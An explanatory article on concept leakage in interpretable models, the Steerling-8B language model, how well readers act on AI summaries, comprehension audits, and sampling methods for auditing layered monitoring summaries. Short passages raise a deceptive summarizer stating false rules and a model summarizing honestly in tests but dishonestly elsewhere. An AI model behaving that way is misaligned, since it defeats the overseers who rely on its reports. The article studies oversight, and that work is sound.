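A concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't cover, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a factory monitor gives "the bearing overheated" a score of 0.62 one night and 0.64 another. A manager would read both as "probably", but in training, the model that produces the scores may have learned to output 0.64 only when the coolant flow also fell, and the model that uses them may have learned to respond to the difference. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values and can hold up to 6.7 bits, while a yes-or-no answer holds at most one.

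*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case where the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is true. In the factory, a pump might need an inspection if its bearing overheated or its coolant fell. The scores below are invented, and the four cases are equally common.

| Bearing overheated | Coolant fell | Inspection needed | "Overheated" score without leakage | "Overheated" score with leakage |
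|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, both versions identify overheating correctly every time. But the leaky score also reveals whether the pump needs an inspection, since that is the case whenever the score is above 0.2. Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage as

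[*I*(score; answer) − *I*(true concept; answer)] / *H*(answer)

where *I* is mutual information and *H* is the number of bits needed to know the answer. Here *H* is 0.81 bits. The true fact about overheating supplies 0.31 of them, and the leaky score supplies all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.50/0.81, or 0.62.

If the second model relies on that score, a correction can do harm. In the second row, an engineer sees that the bearing stayed cool and changes 0.40 to 0. The correction is accurate, but the system now reports that the pump needs no inspection, even though its coolant fell.

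Researchers noticed the problem soon after the method appeared. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when nothing in the first model's training rewards it. They trained a model to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", regardless of whether the digit was odd or even. Yet a second model, trained afterwards on the scores alone, got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores reflected how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, which is a clue to which digit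 the image showed.

### Finding and reducing leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model recognizes a man in a photograph partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. In one pair, which classified images of simple shapes, both models got essentially every concept and answer right. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true values. One model performed as well as a second stage trained on the true values, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. Its concept scores had already been on the correct side of the cutoff, so the replacement only changed scores such as 0.9 to exactly 1. The two models differed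 only in the weight on concept errors during training, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

An auditor should therefore test a bottleneck by correcting its scores, even if they look accurate. A drop in the accuracy of the final predictions is strong evidence of leakage in these models, but good results don't rule it out.

Leakage also grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 groups of models. They give the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts covers that. Training may therefore push hints about the spread into the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change what the second model receives about the spread.

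The simplest remedy is to train the two models independently and round every score to "yes" or "no". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) helps explain why something like this is necessary. It distinguishes representations that keep all the information about a concept from those that also exclude everything else, and an accurate score may still include other information. Rounding turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into "yes", so the second model can't allow for doubt. It also keeps out less of the extra information when the list of concepts is long. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about the input.

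*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption and keeps the two stages independent, so the second can't influence the caption. The intermediate representation is therefore ordinary text again, and the caption may be unfaithful or omit something.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a tree with several levels. Each decision follows a path through the tree, and each branching point has its own concepts. If the input vectors have *d* entries and the tree has *m* branching points, hiding the information in random concepts takes on the order of *m* × *d* concepts, compared with *d* for a single list. With 500 entries and 20 branching points, it takes roughly 10,000 concepts instead of 500. The calculation doesn't cover a first model that training has pushed to hide information, and such a model could need far fewer concepts to do so.

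Levels also let an auditor check for contradictions, even without access to the image. An image that contains a school must contain a building, so if the system reports a school but no building, at least one score is wrong. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often a specific concept is active together with the broader one it implies. Its method more than doubled this rate when the system could activate only a few concepts.

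### Whether leakage can be useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one that also passed 500 unlabeled numbers to its second stage identified 73.3%.

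The second model could rely on the unlabeled numbers and ignore corrections, as several leaky models did. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this with an extra training term that rewards correct answers when every named concept has its true value. The model with 500 extra numbers then improved as it received corrections. It also relied on mostly the same concepts as the model without leakage. Of the five most important concepts for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two separately trained copies of the model without leakage.

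This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent correction. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that neither model can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, so users should prefer the accurate one. But if the second model receives only 22 scores that measure what their names describe, an auditor can see the whole basis of its answer, even when the answer is wrong. If it also receives 500 unlabeled numbers, the named concepts can all look reasonable while the answer depends on something else. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit accidental patterns in its data.

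### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a general language model called Steerling-8B. They first used software to extract topics from millions of documents, merge them into more than 33,000 concepts, and label over a trillion tokens of training text. The concepts range from broad themes such as politics to styles such as sarcasm.

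Just before Steerling produces its output, it splits its internal vector into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is the sum of the active named concepts, each with its own vector and score. *u* is the same kind of sum for unnamed concepts that the model formed in training, and ε is the remainder. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, a program can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of each possible token.

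By Madsen and colleagues' measure, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the predictions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so the share a person can read is smaller. The researchers could have raised the figure to 100% by dropping ε, but they kept ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

A concept's name can be incomplete even when the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues point out that a concept labeled "sports" might also encode gender. The calculation would still show correctly how much the concept affected the output, but the label would leave out part of the reason.

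To test the names, the researchers showed people the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate how well various labels fit. The software's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, labels written by people 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. So the names make sense to readers, at least as descriptions of the words.

Changing a concept was harder than reading it. In an early version, adding a concept's vector made the text mention the concept more than a written prompt did, but made it much less fluent. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the change. Extra training raised the combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what prompting had achieved with the early version.

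Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six older open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. Smaller experiments, which added concepts to otherwise identical designs, suggest that the concepts lower performance modestly and that the drop doesn't grow with model size. No one has yet tested this at the scale of the leading models.

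### The case for readable checkpoints

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that developers should build several such readable points, or *checkpoints*, into a language model's computation. A checkpoint is an intermediate state that people can understand without a separate tool and that the later computation depends on. In Yang's example, an agent handling a customer's refund request exposes the refund amount as a checkpoint, so a supervisor can change it before the agent pays.

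Yang proposes readable checkpoints with ordinary, unreadable computation between them, and argues for this design by ruling out the alternatives. Explanations made after the model has finished come too late to prevent a harmful action. A model's written reasoning may not match its computation. A single bottleneck shows only one point in a long process, so it may not reveal where a mistake began. Language models represent many more concepts than their vectors have entries, so making every part readable by giving each concept its own entry would waste most of that capacity.

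*From Found to Designed* (2026) likewise argues that developers should choose a model's concepts deliberately, as they already choose how it splits text into tokens. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes how to add readable layers to an existing language model without building a new one. A simpler version works outside the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, the system is already a concept bottleneck. Developers use such systems to decide, for example, whether an agent may take its next action.

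Yang's case is strongest for values like a refund amount, which have an exact meaning and an obvious person to check them, and weaker for open-ended reasoning. To show that one checkpoint is not enough, Yang cites a theorem that any efficiently computable function breaks down into simple steps, but people may not have names for those steps. Someone who can read the refund amount also can't tell from it why the agent chose it. If any information can bypass the checkpoint, correcting the amount may not correct what the agent does next. Koh and colleagues raised the same problem in 2020 about adding a direct path from the input to the answer.

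### What a list of concepts leaves out

Labels are expensive because 100 concepts require 100 labels for every training example. As a result, researchers rely on a few datasets. Of 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, in which some labels are wrong, missing or a matter of opinion. Software can supply labels more cheaply, as it did for Steerling, but its mistakes are hard to measure.

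A longer list also creates more chances for error. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a system that checks a completed Sudoku against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. If each check has an independent 1% error rate, the system will reject 24% of correct boards (1 − 0.99<sup>27</sup>). People can help by verifying only the concepts that the system is unsure about, provided they can judge each concept separately.

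No list of named concepts covers every subject. Yang cites Cyc, a project started in the 1980s to write down general knowledge as explicit rules, which never achieved the breadth of a modern language model. Yang also notes that some knowledge doesn't fit exact categories. For instance, people can tell that two words are nearly synonyms without a rule for where similarity ends. A model may also divide the world differently from people, and some of Steerling's unnamed concepts may have no short description in any human language.

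For a monitoring system, the most serious gap in a set of named concepts is the event nobody expected. A factory monitor with scores for heat, coolant and pressure has no score for a new kind of vibration. The next level gets no information about the vibration unless the scores carry more than their names describe, and then the information arrives under the wrong name. Anthropic added written summaries to its misuse classifiers to overcome the same weakness.

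## What a reader can do with the top summary

A summary is useful only if it helps its reader do something. A plant manager uses a shift report to decide whether to stop a pump, and a reviewer at an AI company uses a usage summary to decide whether to investigate an account. Anthropic's staff rated monitoring summaries for accuracy and completeness, but those ratings don't measure how well someone could act on the summary alone. A 2026 experiment tested this directly, with AI models as the readers.

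### Teaching a language in 150 tokens

The researchers wanted to know whether people could oversee AI-produced research through summaries. Suppose AI agents have written 10,000 papers and reports that bear on whether a new model is safe, and someone has to decide whether to release it. Nobody could read them all, so an agent would have to summarize them. The researchers studied a small version of this problem, using invented languages in place of research so that they would know every right answer.

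They built 48 languages from grammar rules found in real ones. In one, the word order is object, subject, verb. A noun for an animal takes the prefix "donu-" when it is the object. The negative word is "fa" if the verb ends in a vowel and "dani" if it ends in a consonant.

For each language, a strong model received 100 phrases with their English translations, worked out the rules and wrote a short summary of them. A weaker model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, then translated 40 new phrases into English. Every model had a glossary, so the summary only had to explain the grammar. The best summaries came from Claude Opus 4.8 with a limit of 150 tokens.

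| What Gemma received besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Opus 4.8's summary | 43% |
| The summary and all 100 examples | 50% |

The gap between 40% and 43% could be due to chance, so the summary was about as useful as the examples. Adding the summary to the examples improved Gemma's score in 39 of the 48 languages. A summary of the wrong language didn't help, and neither did one that Gemma wrote for itself.

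Opus's summary was more useful to Gemma than the complete list of true rules. It was still more useful when the researchers cut that list down to the rules Opus had included, so the advantage came from the wording. A summary can make information about its source easier to use, even though it can't add any.

A model that did the task well did not necessarily summarize well. With the 100 examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summaries helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples. In the language described above, Sonnet's summary gave the wrong word order and stated that the choice between "fa" and "dani" depended on whether the subject was alive. A developer who picked a summarizer by its score on the task could therefore pick a poor one.

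An overseer usually has to check work rather than produce it, so the researchers also asked the weaker models to judge proposed translations. Each wrong translation broke one grammar rule, and guessing would be right half the time. Gemma judged 77% correctly with the best summaries, more than it did with all 100 examples. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not use the summaries to translate at all, but it judged 64% of translations correctly with Opus's summary, compared with 51% with the glossary alone. This is encouraging because a reader who can't do a task may still catch some mistakes in it, although Qwen still misjudged more than a third of the translations.

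Gemma translated worse when the summaries were longer than their best length, by 6.8 percentage points in Opus's case, but longer summaries never made it worse at checking.

The researchers then gave some of the examples the wrong word order to see how the summarizers treated conflicting evidence. Opus often stopped stating a fixed order, while Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong. For the language with the prefix "donu-", Opus wrote that the words could come in any order and that the prefix marked the object. Sonnet repeated its earlier wrong order and added "but flexible".

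Opus's answer is less likely to mislead. But neither summary mentioned that about half the examples shared one order while the rest were scattered among five others. A reader who knew this could have guessed the true order.

The experiment has clear limits. Small models stood in for people, who know more, get tired and would want to ask questions. Each language had exact rules and one right answer per phrase, which is rarely true of research. The test phrases also used each rule as often as the examples did, so omitting a rare exception made little difference, whereas a rare finding about safety might matter more than all the others. Most importantly, the researchers assumed an honest summarizer, but a deceptive one could state a false rule as clearly as a true one.

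### How often people open the sources

A reader with access to the source material could check it to catch a false summary, but people seldom do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

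They also clicked on ordinary search results in only 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% without one. The summaries may not have caused the difference, since this wasn't an experiment, but it remained after the researchers allowed for query type and each person's habits. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the 1% may be slightly too low. Many searches are also trivial, and someone who wants to know when a film came out has little reason to check.

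People may not click much more when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most chatbots above 4 out of 5, including some whose references were often inaccurate. The sample is tiny, but the students had a stronger reason to check than most search engine users.

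Readers who know the material notice problems that an ordinary reader can't. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians left 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. They reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate", an error that could lead to the wrong treatment. There could be more omissions that the physicians didn't notice.

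Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products from Amazon. Participants saw the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

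The summary moved people's attitudes toward its own view by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whichever came first, and when the summary and reviews disagreed, people moved further toward the reviews. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more.

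People using a layered system almost always read the summary first, which is when it influences them most. In the experiment, reading the reviews afterwards could still change people's minds, which suggests that the underlying records are worth reading even after forming an opinion. However, the participants were choosing imaginary purchases for a friend, and four reviews take much less effort to read than a month of sensor logs.

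### Warnings, highlights and better displays

The easiest remedy is a general warning, but it seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested several labels, with 2,610 participants, on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

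More specific help worked better. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers included sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people find errors. A factory could therefore replace "This report may contain errors" with "This report often omits events shorter than five minutes." Explanations were riskier because they could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

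*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested the highlighting of doubtful sentences. Twelve people used AI-written answers to complete quizzes about the internal affairs of fictional companies. Many answers contained planted errors that either contradicted the companies' documents or added something the documents didn't support. Participants could open the documents with a button.

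| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful, so a company that relied on users' opinions might add explanations with no measurable benefit.

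These highlights, which came from GPT-5, were also unusually reliable. GPT-5 flagged every sentence with a planted error and wrongly flagged only 19 of 501 sound ones. In a smaller follow-up, participants did worse when Kamei and colleagues deliberately gave them wrong labels. Highlights also can't mark an omission, because the missing information has no sentence in the summary to highlight.

A better display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In the final study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly. A new display listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. They found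 errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the standard display.

In an earlier test in the same series, participants caught only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A diagram of a layered system could reassure people in the same way, since every layer can look reasonable even when one contains a serious mistake.

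Making evidence easier to use may reduce the effort of checking. When an agent has sorted and filtered a page of apartment listings, an ordinary link may open the page without those settings, and the reader has to recreate them. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) introduces a tool that restores the page as the agent saw it and highlights the relevant part. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort needed for the checks that participants completed correctly. In a separate test, however, it found only 86% of the relevant pages, so a reader who looked at nothing else could miss evidence.

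### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Large organizations had a similar problem long before they used AI. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon named it *uncertainty absorption*, which happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. One of their examples is the series of steps that turns completed questionnaires into a printed table of statistics.

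Recipients of such a report can check whether it contradicts itself or other reports. Beyond that, March and Simon argued, recipients have to judge it mainly by how much they trust its source. People who absorb uncertainty therefore gain influence, because others act on their "facts" and can seldom check them. Large organizations can't avoid this entirely, because their managers don't have time to examine all the evidence.

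Doubt can disappear between levels. Suppose the first model in the factory estimates a 70% chance that a blocked pipe made pump 4 overheat, but writes "A blocked pipe made pump 4 overheat." The second model treats this as certain. It estimates that a pump with a blocked pipe has a 70% chance of failing within a week, and writes "Pump 4 has a blocked pipe and will fail within a week." The manager reads this as fact, but the chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

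The idea fits layered text summaries well. For example, Sonnet gave the reader a rule about word order without indicating how many examples contradicted it. Opus reported a looser rule but also left out the counts. Passing on only a conclusion also makes later checks less useful. In 44 of the 95 failed agent runs described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that an agent had approved something it should have questioned. Depending on the run, the agent needed to check where a claimed fact came from, what state a website was in, or whether the team was working on the right task, none of which it could do by rereading the same report.

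The comparison with an organization fails in several ways. In 1958, sending evidence to a manager meant copying and carrying paper. A layered system can store every signal, and a reader with permission could open the right one in seconds. The evidence goes unread mostly because people don't look at it or because privacy rules stop them, as with the outside researchers who used Clio.

A manager can also ask employees how sure they were, and learn over the years which ones tend to exaggerate. A model asked the same question later may have only the note and the log to go on, and its explanation of why it wrote the note may be a confabulation. Companies replace models often, so what a reader learns about one model's habits may not apply to the next. But a developer can test a model on thousands of cases with known answers, which no manager could do with an employee.

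March and Simon were describing conclusions that someone had drawn from evidence, so their idea explains how "probably" disappears from a report, but not how a summary comes to include a grinding noise that nobody heard. It also applies less directly to levels that exchange vectors, where the uncertainty may survive until a model writes a sentence.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

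If readers have to take the summary on trust, an organization can at least make sure that somebody understands the material beneath it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing for this understanding at AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the people who approve it may know it only through other models' reports.

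A *comprehension audit* resembles the oral defense of a thesis:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it in detail.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.
3. The participants explain the work. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze anything or to answer questions.
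4. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

At least one person on the team must have a thorough answer to each important question about the design, the code and the research process. The team must also be familiar with the main results and how it analyzed them. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. The auditors give the team little time to prepare because they are looking for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it.

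After a failure, the company must stop developing the work and pause any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions. Individuals would face no punishment, so they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

The auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>). If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. The method is therefore suited to detecting a decline in understanding across a company, but not to finding a single project that nobody understands.

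Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects to show that human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. This is weak evidence about how well reviewers understood the code, because contributors were submitting far more of it, which spreads the same number of comments over more lines, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

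The experiments with readers strengthen the case for the audits. People accept an answer because the process behind it looks reasonable, and a better display can increase their confidence in a wrong one, so asking people how well they understand their work is a poor test. Someone who has read only a summary might describe an experiment fluently but be unable to explain what happened when part of it failed. The prospect of an audit might also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify automated advice.

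### Whether understanding is worth its cost

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. The auditors would need the same expertise as the staff they examine, and few people have it. Nobody knows how often two auditors would give the same grade, though the pilot's target is 90% agreement.

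The main alternative is to trust a summarizer that has a good record. Doctors rely on blood tests that most of them couldn't carry out, because laboratories have checked the tests on samples of known content. Readers could come to trust a summarizer in the same way. If comparing one summary with its sources takes half an hour, the 1,000 hours for the pilot would be enough for 2,000 comparisons. For a factory's shift reports, that would probably be a better use of the time than examining the plant manager.

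Understanding also doesn't guarantee being right. A team can explain every detail of a badly designed experiment, and the proposed grading rules explicitly don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone proves that AI review is adequate. But human review hasn't met that standard either, since participants misjudged about a quarter of an agent's answers.

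A model's good test record covers only the kinds of material and error in the tests. It gives little protection against a model that summarizes honestly in tests and dishonestly elsewhere. A summary of 10,000 research papers has no answer key, so someone has to understand at least part of the research to judge whether the summary makes sense.

Comprehension audits are therefore most worthwhile for a small number of decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to use a new training method or release a model. About 50 hours is a modest amount of work for such a decision. But no team could understand all the conversations in a monitoring system that covers millions of them, so its operators have to depend on tested summaries. Auditors could still ask those operators what each level's instructions leave out and which kinds of error their tests would have missed.

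## Tracing a summary back to its sources

An auditor can check an operator's answers only if the system has kept a record of what each level received and produced. With such a record, an audit has five steps:

1. The operator keeps the signals and every intermediate representation, unchanged.
2. For each intermediate representation, the system records which model and prompt produced it, and from which inputs.
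3. Each claim in a summary carries a *source link*, a reference to the items below that should support it.
4. The auditor opens some or all of the links and compares the claims with the items.
5. The auditor also reads a sample of the items that no claim cites.

Suppose an auditor reads in the factory's shift report that pump 4 overheated because an operator closed a valve. The claim links to an hourly note with the same explanation, and the note links to a sensor log with no data on valves, so the model that wrote the note invented the explanation. If the note had mentioned only the overheating, the model that wrote the shift report would have been at fault. With just the log and the shift report, the auditor could tell that the claim was unsupported, but not which model to fix.

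The operator can use the record of models and prompts to see how far a fault extends. If a prompt didn't include an instruction to report durations, every note written with it may lack them, and the operator can find those notes and rewrite them from the stored readings. The auditor can also rerun the same model and prompt. An omission that recurs in nine runs out of ten is systematic at that level and will affect other notes too.

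Keeping every summary and its sources conflicts with privacy. Even a short summary can reveal what someone did, so Anthropic applies the same access controls to its monitoring summaries as to the original interactions, according to Sumers and colleagues. Deleting the originals early would protect users better, but then nobody could check an old summary against them, even if it still affected how staff treat an account.

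### What links can and can't reveal

*TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that displays a scientific paper as a tree of summaries. A language model summarizes the paragraphs, then summarizes those summaries for each section, and continues up the tree. Because all six graduate researchers they interviewed had doubts about relying on language models for peer review, the developers instructed the model to attach a source reference to every key point. Readers can hold the cursor over the end of a point to see the reference and compare the two.

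For a paragraph, the program shows the original text beside the summary. For a section with several parts, it shows the summaries of those parts, so a reader has to go further down to reach the original text. A reader who stops there has checked the summary only against other summaries. The labelers' checks on OpenAI's book summaries had the same weakness.

The model writes the references too, so they can be wrong. A program can detect a reference to a passage that doesn't exist, but it takes more careful reading to notice when a real passage covers the right subject without supporting the claim.

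Links to sources can expose a fabricated claim, because no source supports it, but even flawless links can't reveal an omitted fact, because only claims that appear in the summary have links. Suppose a usage summary covers 200 interactions and accurately cites six, all of which show someone testing web pages. If one of the other 194 is a purchase of dangerous chemicals, an auditor could open every link and find nothing wrong.

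TreeReader makes omissions easier to notice because it also lists every section, whether or not a key point cites it. A reader can see, for example, that the summary leaves out the section on limitations. This works for a paper with a few dozen parts, but nobody could scan a list of a million conversations.

When a usage summary pointed to a possible violation, Anthropic's reviewers opened both the interactions it cited and a random sample. The cited interactions showed whether the suspicion had any basis, and the random sample could show whether they were typical, since a model can pick three alarming cases out of thousands of ordinary ones.

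A random sample can also reveal something the summary left out, but it will probably miss a single event. A reviewer who read ten of the 194 uncited interactions in the example would have about a 5% chance of finding the chemical purchase. The reviewers opened only accounts whose summaries looked suspicious, so an audit for omissions also needs a random sample of accounts that the system rated harmless.

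### How much a random sample can prove

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For a small *p*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, so *p* is about ln(20)/*n*, or 3/*n*. After 300 checks without an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If one of the 300 items is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

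The formula assumes that the auditor notices every error and that the operator has no influence over which items the auditor gets. The experiments with readers showed that people often miss errors. If an auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

An auditor can sample either claims from the summary or records from the sources. Checking 300 random claims against their sources lets the auditor estimate an upper limit on the rate of unsupported statements, but it doesn't reveal omissions. To find those, the auditor has to start from 300 random records and ask whether each one should have affected the summary.

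This works well for common omissions and badly for rare ones. If one record in 10,000 matters, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one is

1 − 0.9999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 3%

The auditor would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. At two minutes per record, that is 1,000 hours of reading.

### Choosing which records to read

Targeted sampling improves these odds by concentrating on records that are more likely to matter. Suppose a system holds a million records, of which 100 matter. A quick screen, such as a classifier or a keyword search, flags 20,000 records, including 80 of the important ones. Important records make up 0.4% of the flagged records, compared with 0.01% of the full set, so checking 300 flagged records gives a 70% chance of finding at least one that matters.

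The other 20 important records are outside the flagged group, possibly because they are of a kind that nobody anticipated. An auditor who reads only flagged records will never discover that kind. Reading 200 flagged records and 100 random unflagged ones lowers the chance of finding an important record to about 55%, but it gives the auditor some chance of learning what the screen misses. The random sample also lets the auditor put an upper limit on how common other errors are among the unflagged records.

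Auditors can use known weaknesses to choose what to check. In an agent's compacted history, they should look first for the user's prohibitions and working instructions, which summaries dropped far more often than instructions about what to build. In a clustering system, good candidates include the records farthest from the center of their cluster. In a monitoring system, they include interactions that the first level described as harmful but the usage summary doesn't cite.

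Some problems, such as pump 4 overheating night after night, can't be seen in any single record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper on human oversight, notes that warning signs may appear only in aggregate or be spread across the parts of a system. To find such a pattern, the auditor has to sample whole groups of records, such as all the notes about one pump for a month. The *n* in the formula is then the number of pumps sampled, so the same amount of reading gives weaker evidence about how common the problem is.

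People may be unable to keep up with even a sample. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents already produce intermediate outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government agencies, suggests that AI auditors could in theory examine every case and pass the doubtful ones to people. It also warns that such auditors may add their own errors and biases.

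Even if an AI auditor checks every record, most of its alarms can be false when important records are rare. If it reads the million records above, catches 90% of those that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A person would then have to read about 112 flagged records to find each important one, compared with about 10,000 records without the auditor. But an auditor built on the same model as the summarizer may miss the same things the summarizer did.

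### Checking a summary against what happens next

When an agent compacts its history, the summary needs to keep the facts that the agent's remaining work depends on. An ordinary comparison of the summary with its source can't identify those facts. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to observe some of that work before the summary takes effect.

The agent normally waits for the summary and then relies on it, so its later actions are consistent with any mistake in the summary and don't reveal it. In one web research task, the agent was considering Tom, Declan and Brian as possible answers and had partly verified Tom. The summary listed only Declan and Brian. The agent investigated Declan next and never returned to Tom, who was the right answer. In a coding task, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary's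 instruction was to remove them everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it. Omissions like the one in the web research task made up about 90% of the failures.

Slipstream lets the agent keep working from its full history while the summary is being written. The agent completes an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in coding. Because the summary has no influence on these steps, they show what the agent does next with its full memory. A judge, by default the same model as the agent, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. In the first example, the agent would have gone on verifying Tom, and the judge could have noticed that he was missing from the summary.

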